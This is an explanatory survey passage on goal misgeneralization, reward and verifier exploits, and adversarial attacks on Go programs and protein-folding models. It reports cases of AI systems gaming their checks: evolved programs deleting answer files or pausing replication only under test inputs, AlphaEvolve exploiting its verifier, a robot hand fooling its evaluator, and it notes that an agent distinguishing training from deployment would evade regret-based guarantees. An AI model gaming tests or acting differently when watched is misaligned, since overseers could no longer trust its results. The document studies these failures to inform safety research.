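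A student project on the same network, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined channel 121 of the last convolutional layer, nearer the output. In mazes like those in training, a high total activation in this channel almost always meant that the cheese was upwards. When the total was high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, usually towards the corner. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. Together the two studies suggest that the network detected the cheese well enough, but that later parts turned this information into directions that were reliable only in the training mazes.

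### Why training tolerates a proxy

Although 2% of random levels repaired the CoinRun agent, a few varied examples may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A level is "exposing" if pursuing the proxy there can reduce true reward. Suppose 1% of training levels are exposing, and rewards are scaled so that the best possible total in a level is 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy earns 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the rest, so its average is only 0.01 below the best. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of it, it can stop at this policy.

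Their first theorem generalises the example. Let α be the share of exposing levels in training, β the larger share in deployment, and ε the distance from the optimum that training tolerates. On an exposing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy loses more than C of the true reward. If α ≤ ε, training would accept some policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true reward there. Whether training finds this policy depends on which behaviours the network learns most easily.

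The proposed remedy replaces average reward with regret, the gap between what a policy earns in a level ℓ and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π, ℓ) = max V(π′, ℓ) − V(π, ℓ)

V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Minimax-regret training aims to find the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses levels to maximize that regret. In the example, the adversary would present only the exposing levels, and the proxy policy's regret would rise from 0.01 to 1.

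According to the other theorem, every policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best true reward in deployment, for any mixture of the same levels. Because a policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in all of them, so the minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels. The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce the levels that expose a wrong goal and that the reward is correct in them. Designers who did not foresee a situation may well have written the wrong reward for it.

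Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid mazes, where the proxy goals were reaching a corner, reaching a dish that usually held the cheese, and collecting keys. They varied the share of levels that exposed the proxy from 0.001% to 10%. Agents given ordinary training on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized in the corner and key mazes until about 10% of levels exposed the proxy, and in the dish maze until about 1%. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

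Their simpler regret method keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL, a more flexible method, also makes small random edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, all the regret methods generalised correctly when 1% of levels were exposing levels. ACCEL did so in all three mazes at every share of exposing levels above zero, provided it could compute each level's best possible reward exactly.

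That computation is practical only in small mazes. A practical substitute for the best possible reward is the highest reward the agent has earned in the level. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it usually opens one, its best result equals its usual result, so the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret, ignoring delays, is two chests. In keys and chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed when levels that expose the wrong goal were so rare that the adversary hardly met any. When training included none, ACCEL succeeded only in a version whose edits could create them.

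### How far the evidence reaches

Researchers deliberately built most of these failures as demonstrations. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples are therefore weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralization happens in practice. The agent that followed the anti-expert is better evidence, because nobody designed it to fail.

The wrong goals of these small agents are as simple as a direction or a colour, and the agents fail visibly. A mouse whose only input is a picture of a maze cannot fake good behaviour for its overseers, and moving the cheese is enough to reveal its proxy goal. Minimax-regret training also depends on visible failures, since the adversary can penalise a wrong goal only in levels where the agent acts on it. If a general agent could tell training from deployment, deployment would be a level that the adversary cannot produce, and the theorem would not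 cover it.

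## Strategies nobody expected

The rules of a game define what counts as a win but not how to achieve it. A program that tries many moves and keeps whatever scores well may therefore settle on play that no person would have chosen. This may be a new strategy within the rules, such as a strong Go move that experts had overlooked, or an exploit, which earns a high score through a flaw in the simulator or in the program that checks the result. Krakovna and colleagues say there is no objective way to distinguish the two. In most of the cases below, people did tell them apart, but only afterwards and by using something other than the score.

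### Moves 37 and 78

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, so the program could estimate how likely a human was to play any given move. In game 2 against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, it put the chance of a human playing its own 37th move at one in ten thousand. That figure comes from Fan Hui, the professional who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015. Google Arts & Culture quotes him as saying that no experienced player would ever have made the move.

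The search formula explains how such a move can be chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 1 and that move A has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.05. Move X has a probability of 0.0001 and no visits, so its average counts as 0. After 10,000 simulations, nearly all of them through A, A scores about 0.055 and X only 0.01. X's exploration bonus keeps growing with the total number of visits, and after about 260,000 simulations X overtakes A and is visited for the first time. If the network values the resulting position at 0.30, X's score rises to about 0.33 and the search returns to it repeatedly. A low human probability therefore delays a move, but the search can still choose it if it runs long enough and the move turns out well. Bailey infers on similar grounds in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value.

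AlphaGo won the game, but one win is weak evidence that the move was good, since the rest of the game also contributed. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine until he saw the move, which convinced him that it was creative.

In their *Science* paper, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero gave up pieces in several chess games for a long-term advantage. They took this as a sign that it judged positions more by context than earlier chess programs, which relied on hand-written rules. AlphaZero also found common human openings on its own, so learning without human games does not always lead away from human habit. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* describes a shogi program that beat human players by moving its king to the middle of the board, which people usually avoid.

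In game 4, the surprise was Lee's 78th move, which many professionals called the "divine move". He won when AlphaGo resigned at move 180. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate fell sharply only around move 87, so for about eight moves anyone relying on it would have thought AlphaGo was comfortably ahead. Aja Huang of DeepMind said in June that the team had fixed the weakness, and that the program would now keep its advantage after move 78.

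### Hide-and-seek

Unlike the designers of a Go program, who know every rule of the game, the designers of a physics simulator may not know everything its exact rules permit. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers by self-play. The agents could move around an arena with walls, boxes and two ramps, and they could grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 point otherwise, while the seekers earned the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 96 of the 240 steps, and nobody scored during that time. Agents earned nothing for touching objects.

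The strategies changed as training went on:

1. Hiders ran away and seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to make a fort.
3. After another 75 million, seekers pushed a ramp up to the fort and jumped in.
4. After another 10 million, hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there before building.
5. After about 380 million games in total, seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the fort.
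6. After 458 million, hiders locked the boxes as well before building.

The researchers had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth, which they called box surfing, was possible because the simulator applied an agent's moving force whether or not the agent was touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held it could therefore move the box with itself. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that the team had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

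Packt Hub lists other ways the agents used the physics engine. Hiders removed ramps from the play area by exploiting how the simulator handled contact between objects. Seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, when leaving the play area carried no penalty, hiders took a box and ran with it endlessly.

Box surfing is hard to classify. Baker and colleagues count it as a stage of strategy and later list it among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. The seekers did find the hiders, so the score was correct under the rules of the game. But the researchers wanted behaviour that made physical sense, and the score did not measure that.

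In one variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, who could not move for the first half of the game. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and built a small fort around them, which did not exploit any flaw in the simulated physics. These agents had no human opponents, so their inventiveness is not evidence of superhuman skill.

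### Programs that fooled the checker

Digital evolution copies computer programs with random changes, scores each copy with a "fitness function" and makes further copies of the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 anecdotes of unexpected results, chosen from 90 that researchers had submitted. Because the anecdotes were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often such results occur, but many include a precise explanation of the cause.

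In 1997, for example, a researcher named Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number representing it became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a violent stop as a gentle one.

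Another project evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. Because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all the other candidates then received perfect scores.

A more recent system, AlphaEvolve from Google DeepMind, replaces the random changes with a language model that rewrites the best programs so far. It is less narrow than AlphaZero because a general model writes the programs, but each search still pursues a single kind of score. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 of them and matched it in 36. In one improvement,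 AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that touch a central one in eleven dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record. This counts as a new strategy rather than an exploit because the search came close enough to an exact arrangement for mathematicians to prove that one exists.

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in its verifier, the program that computes the score. It happened in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function f that makes the following score as large as possible:

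score(f) = min ∫ f(x) f(x+t) dx / (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

The minimum is over all shifts t from 0 to 1. The top of the fraction measures how much f overlaps with a copy of itself moved by t, and the bottom is the square of the area under f, counting any negative parts as positive. Mathematicians had proved that the best possible score lies between 0.37 and 0.411. The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically. It always eventually found a highly irregular function for which the estimates were so badly wrong that it got an impossibly high score.

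Similar loopholes arise when a verifier checks a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative and the verifier checks it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function −sin²(10πx) is zero at each of these points and negative everywhere between them, so it passes. In other cases the verifier used a cheap language model, and the system exploited the model's unreliable answers.

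The remedies either slow the checking or restrict which solutions are allowed. For the overlap problem, the researchers would now allow only functions made of flat steps with fixed widths and limited heights. For another problem, they compared a fast verifier that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later AlphaEvolve study, leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

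### What an overseer could tell, and when

An overseer who doubts a strange move in Go can wait for the end of the game, or play many games from the same position. The rules determine the result, regardless of how the program evaluated the move. This check works only if wins reflect skill at the game. In a 1997 university tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by placing a mark extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The move was legal and the wins stood, but they were not evidence of skill.

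Waiting does not help when the checker is flawed, because an exploit and a genuine solution receive the same high score. Feldt became suspicious because the solutions were too good too soon, and the researchers repairing programs became suspicious because perfect scores appeared suddenly. Georgiev and colleagues had a proof that no score could exceed 0.411, but if the faulty integration had inflated a poor function's score only to 0.39, the result would have looked like a new record until somebody recomputed it.

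The hide-and-seek scores were even less informative. Hiders' rewards kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. When box surfing began, the researchers' measure of how far boxes moved rose only slightly, so the behavior was much easier to notice by watching the agents play.

All of these checks happened after the search had found the exploit. OpenAI's researchers had built the environment but did not know everything it allowed, so they could hardly have listed the forbidden behaviours in advance. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the same difficulty arises outside simulators. For example, the designers of a system that routes real traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the road network's software has no security holes.

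### Misleading a test without trying to

One case in digital evolution looks very much like deception. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. Performing certain tasks let them run faster, and so replicate faster. To prevent these gains, Ofria had the system measure each new mutant in a separate test environment and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

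The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test but replicated quickly everywhere else. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms that spread after this change performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still gain from the task afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each family line as it replicated and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

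Lehman and colleagues describe the organisms as "playing dead", but the organisms need not have represented Ofria or his purpose. Mutations produced many variants, the test deleted those that replicated quickly under its inputs, and some of the survivors replicated slowly only under those inputs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object from human judgements of its behaviour. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that the evaluator thought it had succeeded. The evaluator's approval was enough to reinforce this behaviour, whether or not the hand's network contained any information about cameras or people.

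AlphaEvolve is a less clear case, because its language model was presumably trained on a lot of text about tests and how programs pass them. But its search keeps the programs that score highest, so programs that exploit a loophole can spread through the population even if the model was not trying to cheat when it wrote them. When Georgiev and colleagues write that the system cheated, they mean that its functions exploited the verifier. They do not report any attempt to deceive the mathematicians, who could easily see the impossible scores.

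## How superhuman Go programs are beaten

Training can find exploits in another player as well as in a simulator or a program that checks results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent, called the victim. The victim was KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and was the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. The adversarial policy won about 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human, even though beginners can beat the policy.

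### Training against a frozen victim

KataGo's network stayed fixed and only the adversary learned, whereas in self-play both sides learn. The adversary began with random parameters and a much smaller network, which needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's. Like AlphaZero, it learned from the results of its games, but it trained only on positions from its own turns, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

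The adversary also searches differently. AlphaZero's search uses one network for both players, so it mostly explores the replies that network rates highly. The adversary's search uses KataGo's network on KataGo's turns and picks each reply at random, with the probabilities that network gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the adversary can set a trap worth −0.8 to it if KataGo defends and 0.9 if KataGo plays elsewhere. An ordinary search would settle on the defence as the likely reply and value the trap at about −0.8. But if KataGo's network gives the defending move a probability of only 5%, the adversary's search values the trap at 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.815, and the adversary sets it.

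This method predicts KataGo accurately only when KataGo plays without search. The researchers also tried running KataGo's own search at each of its turns in the adversary's search, but this multiplies the computation. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, each move could take about 2.5 million visits, so they relied mainly on the first method.

To train the adversary, the researchers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the outputs, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but they did not use the network's parameters. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

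A random network loses nearly every game against a strong one, so it learns little about how to win. The researchers therefore started with an early, weak version of KataGo that played without search, and moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won more than half its games. After eleven versions without search, they kept the last KataGo network and increased its search in steps from 2 visits to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate before most steps. The adversary also learned from lost games, because its network was trained to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end.

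### Winning by passing

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. A player may pass instead, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in regions bordered only by their stones. Before counting, human players agree on which stones could not avoid capture and remove them. The computer rules in these matches removed such stones only from areas that the opponent would keep even by passing on every turn.

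The researchers' first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where a person would regard them as dead. KataGo, playing without search, then passed, and so did the adversary. KataGo's large regions counted for neither player because stones of both colours bordered them. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its value head estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, but it lost by about 86 points when the adversary passed.

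This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games and took only 0.13% as much computing power to train as KataGo, but the result is weak evidence about KataGo's skill at Go. KataGo would have won under the scoring rules people normally use. Wang and colleagues point out that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. So KataGo did make a real error, but it was about when to stop playing. The attack also failed against a small amount of search. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%. Running KataGo's own search inside the adversary's raised that to 88%, but this version won only 8% of games when KataGo used 16 visits.

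The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside its own safe territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version. Repeating the training against the patched version produced a different attack.

### Capturing a ring

The new attack depends on the rules of capture. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the grid lines. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group lives if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An opposing stone played into one eye while the other is still open would have no liberties and capture nothing, so the opponent can never fill both.

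A block of white stones three points high and five wide, with the second and fourth points of the middle row empty, has two eyes, so its 13 stones live. A ring of 20 black stones surrounds the block. White's stones fill every point that the ring touches on the inside, so its liberties can only be among the 24 points just outside it. In this example, safe white stones occupy 20 of those points, and one of the other four leads to a strong black group. If Black plays there, the ring joins that group and is safe. If Black plays elsewhere, White takes the point. The ring then has three liberties, no eyes and no way out, so White can capture it whatever Black does. The capture moves 20 points from Black to White.

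KataGo often makes this mistake with much larger groups. An expert on the team analysed a game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began a small square of four stones that looked dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones, which joined into a ring. More than a hundred moves later, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that the expert thought even a person with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere, and the adversary's move 189 made the capture unavoidable.

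In a typical game against the adversary, KataGo's value head puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. AlphaGo's estimate was also slow to fall after Lee Sedol's move 78, but that was a single position, whereas the adversary can produce such positions repeatedly. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once.

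### How often the attack works

In all of these matches, the adversary used 600 visits per move. It played against the unpatched KataGo network of 2022, before KataGo's developers began training the network on ring positions.

| KataGo's visits per move | Estimated strength | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Weak professional | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | Superhuman | 97.3% | 1,000 |
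| 1,000,000 | Superhuman | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | Superhuman | 72% | 50 |

Against the patched version of KataGo, the adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 95.7% when it used 4,096 visits per move. At ten million visits, KataGo searches about 17,000 times as much as the adversary and would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary played only 50 games at that setting, so its true win rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

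The adversary usually wins or loses by a wide margin because it gives up most of the board to build the ring. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games from FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, includes eight games at ten million visits. The adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

More search helps KataGo. The team's expert picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each at its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. However, an adversary trained against deeper search sets up captures that take more moves to complete. When it played KataGo at ten million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture, compared with 6.4 at 1,600 visits. The researchers also tested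 KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor. KataGo's network took at least 15,881 days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing power, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Most of the adversary's computing went to running KataGo's search during training, as the adversary played only about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

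### Beaten by a beginner, copied by an expert

Wang and colleagues showed that their adversaries beat KataGo without being stronger Go players, since weak human players can beat them. Tony Wang, a novice at Go, played the ring-building adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in both of their games, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. The ring-building adversary also played the public on KGS, an online Go server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games. In all these games, the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves with KataGo's network, which put it at some disadvantage. The researchers doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

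The attack also worked against programs that the adversary had never trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, at superhuman settings. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. In a comment on an online essay, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team estimated that a human who scored 3.5% against the world's top player would rank among the best 250. The adversary plays like a beginner, so its few wins probably came from the same weakness. The game records show that it won them by capturing rings.

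Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes the method. The player makes a small group that can just barely live inside the program's territory and lets the program surround it. The player then loosely encircles the surrounding stones and fills their liberties while the program plays elsewhere. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He lost the other game because the program had enough points elsewhere, even though he captured the surrounding stones. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits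 per move.

A specific sequence of moves would stop working once the opponent replied differently, so Pelrine's wins are stronger evidence than the adversary's that the program makes a general misjudgement. Other players have since repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses these results to argue that no Go program should be called superhuman, because strong human players can beat the best ones. A commenter objected that people were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found with a large training budget. The author replied that a chess player who prepares with a computer still wins the game, and that a match score does not show where a player's knowledge came from. The commenter was not fully convinced, and said that if someone could question a simulation of Magnus Carlsen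 millions of times before beating him, it would be unclear whose win it was. The author answered that Carlsen surely has weaknesses, but probably none that a generally weak player could exploit.

They agree on what happened, and the word "superhuman" can be defined to suit either side. A rating measures average strength, the expected score against the opponents that a player usually meets. Worst-case strength is the lowest expected score against any possible opponent:

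average = E[score against o], for an opponent o drawn from the usual pool

worst case = min over all o of E[score against o]

Suppose one in a thousand of KataGo's opponents knows the ring attack and always wins with it, while KataGo beats everyone else. KataGo's average score is then 0.999, and its worst-case score is 0.

A player's exploitability is the gap between its worst-case score and the score a perfect player would get against another perfect player, which is 0.5 if the colours alternate. The adversary scored 0.973 against KataGo at 4,096 visits, leaving KataGo with 0.027. KataGo's exploitability at that setting is therefore at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5, and it could be higher because a better adversary might exist.

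Wang and colleagues' evidence that KataGo is superhuman at these settings is indirect. They started from ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and chained together results between programs. They estimated KataGo's rating at 512 visits to be 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the best human. This method assumes that a player who beats a second player will also beat anyone the second player beats, which is not always true, as the adversary's results show. But the estimated lead is over 600 points, and the adversary was trained specifically to break this pattern, so the estimate is probably reliable for ordinary play.

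*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes a similar argument about chess. Its main example is a fortress, a position where one side has extra pieces but cannot break through. A person can see that this is a draw because the weaker side can move its king back and forth forever. Stockfish rates the stronger side as clearly winning until its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Stockfish's developers are in effect optimising average strength. A commenter explained that they accept a change only if it passes tests in self-play, and that code to detect fortresses has not added enough strength to justify its complexity.

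The post concludes that Stockfish still beats every human, so an AI system could have similar gaps and still win a contest for control of the future. This is a good reply when opponents meet the system unprepared, but it is weaker when the system stays fixed and opponents can study it for as long as they like, as the researchers did with KataGo. KataGo's weakness is also more serious. When Stockfish misjudges a fortress, it usually draws a game it could have won, whereas KataGo's error lets a much weaker player beat it. Language models face a similar problem when users search for prompts that get around their training.

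### Beyond Go

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They report that Timbers and colleagues, working at the same time with a similar method, won 90% of games against a replica of AlphaZero without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. But those games were also Go, and Wang and colleagues estimate that the replica with 800 visits was somewhere between a top-300 human and slightly superhuman. The Stockfish post reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program in AlphaZero's style, does no better on fortresses. The chess evidence is much weaker than the Go result because it involves a few positions that people chose, and no opponent was trained to steer a game towards them.

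Protein models provide a test outside games. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, often with a pocket (the binding site) that holds a smaller molecule. AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict both the protein's shape and the molecule's position. On one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 places the molecule within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether the models respond correctly when the binding site is changed so much that the molecule should no longer fit.

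They replaced every amino acid that touched the molecule, first with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts, then with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket, and finally with amino acids of very different size and chemical properties. They began by testing four models on the protein CDK2, which binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. With the glycine version, all four models still predicted ATP in the same place. With the other versions, some predictions shifted but still favoured the original pocket, and several put atoms on top of one another.

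The researchers then made the same changes to 285 protein–molecule pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the pairs it had predicted correctly before the changes kept the same predicted position afterwards. The model's confidence score did little to identify these cases. Among predictions that scored above 80 out of 100, between 42% and 52% kept the original position, depending on the change, compared with 78% for the unchanged pairs.

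Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of the example proteins to check whether the molecule should have moved. ATP stayed bound to unaltered CDK2 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42% of the time, so the models' predictions for that version may not be badly wrong. It stayed bound to the other two versions 0% of the time, which makes those errors much clearer. The researchers did not simulate the 285 pairs. They think the models fail because the predictions rely on the sequences and structures of related proteins, and a search for relatives probably returns the same ones after a few amino acids change.

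Like KataGo, the protein models perform very well on ordinary cases and can fail, sometimes with high confidence, on cases unlike their training data. But the researchers designed the altered proteins by hand, whereas the Go adversary found its positions through training and could reach them in a real game.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made larger changes to 200 proteins, replacing up to 70% of the amino acids with ones chosen to disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted roughly the original fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. They did not test the altered proteins in a laboratory, but it is unlikely that so many would keep their shape. ESMFold, a model that predicts structure without looking up related proteins, changed its predictions much more,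 but it is less accurate on ordinary proteins.

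## Attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why Go should be one of the easier places to repair a weakness like this. Go programs are far stronger than people in ordinary play, a lead that image classifiers and language models did not have at the time. An attacker can only place a stone or pass. In image recognition, better resistance to manipulated images can reduce accuracy on normal ones, but a perfect Go player would play perfectly against any opponent. The ring attack is also a definite target, which people can recognise and easily teach novices to defend against.

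The team, which included several of the researchers who had found the attack, tested three repairs: training on hand-made ring positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of network. All three made attacks harder, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program, nearly always by capturing a ring.

### What would count as robust

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness. A program is *human-robust* if it does not lose in situations that a person would handle correctly. The definition involves a hypothetical observer who knows everything about a game and may hand some of the program's decisions to a player of ordinary skill who has no hindsight. If that player would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result, the program is not human-robust. Against most ring attacks, the player only needs to capture the attacker's small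 group inside the ring before the ring falls. The researchers think an amateur would defend correctly virtually every time.

*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack. For a program π, it is

R_p(π) = the least computing needed to train an opponent that beats π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

where the opponent may use no more computing per move than π does. Dividing by the cost of training π gives a relative figure. By the researchers' newer estimate, the original attack, which won 97% of games at 4,096 visits, used about 10% as much computing as its victim. KataGo's relative robustness at p = 0.03 was therefore at most 0.10 at that setting. Experiments can only give upper limits of this sort, because somebody may find a cheaper attack.

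*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a program's results improve as it searches more. The baseline is how much the program improves against a copy of itself limited to a fixed number of visits. If extra search helps less against an attacker than against the copy, the program is poor at using search to overcome the weakness.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began the first repair. From December 2022, KataGo's public training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

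This worked against the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, KataGo's network of May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it even without search. With search, the defended networks stopped losing to it altogether. The researchers then fine-tuned the adversary by continuing its training against the defended network. The fine-tuned adversary won 188 of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

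Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later networks. All the attackers in the table used 600 visits per move. The last column compares each attacker's training, including that of any attackers it started from, with the training of the network it beat.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
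| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The researchers put the superhuman threshold for the December 2023 network at 64 visits, so none of these wins came against a weak setting. Between December and May, Wu added positions from the two newest attacks to KataGo's training. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. The researchers then produced the larger ring by fine-tuning an older adversary for 293 days of computing. The adversary's win rate was still rising when they stopped.

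The paper reports that fine-tuning raised the attack's win rate from zero back to 92%, using 8% of the computing that went into the defence. The 92% must come from games with less search than 4,096 visits, because the best result at 4,096 was 75%. The 8% seems to compare about 1,450 days of fine-tuning with the 18,400 days that KataGo trained between the last network without ring positions and May 2024. But KataGo spent nearly all of that time on ordinary self-play. If ring games made up 0.3% of it, they took about 55 days, so the defence probably took less computing than the attack that broke it.

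### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The attack does not involve a ring. The researchers wanted variety, so they started from an early version of their adversary that had not yet learned to build rings.

KataGo needlessly adds a second stone beside one that the attacker could already capture. The attacker captures both by placing one stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but this would restore the board to what it was before KataGo added the second stone, and the rule against repeating positions forbids that. The attacker uses the free move to make a second eye, which brings a dead group back to life.

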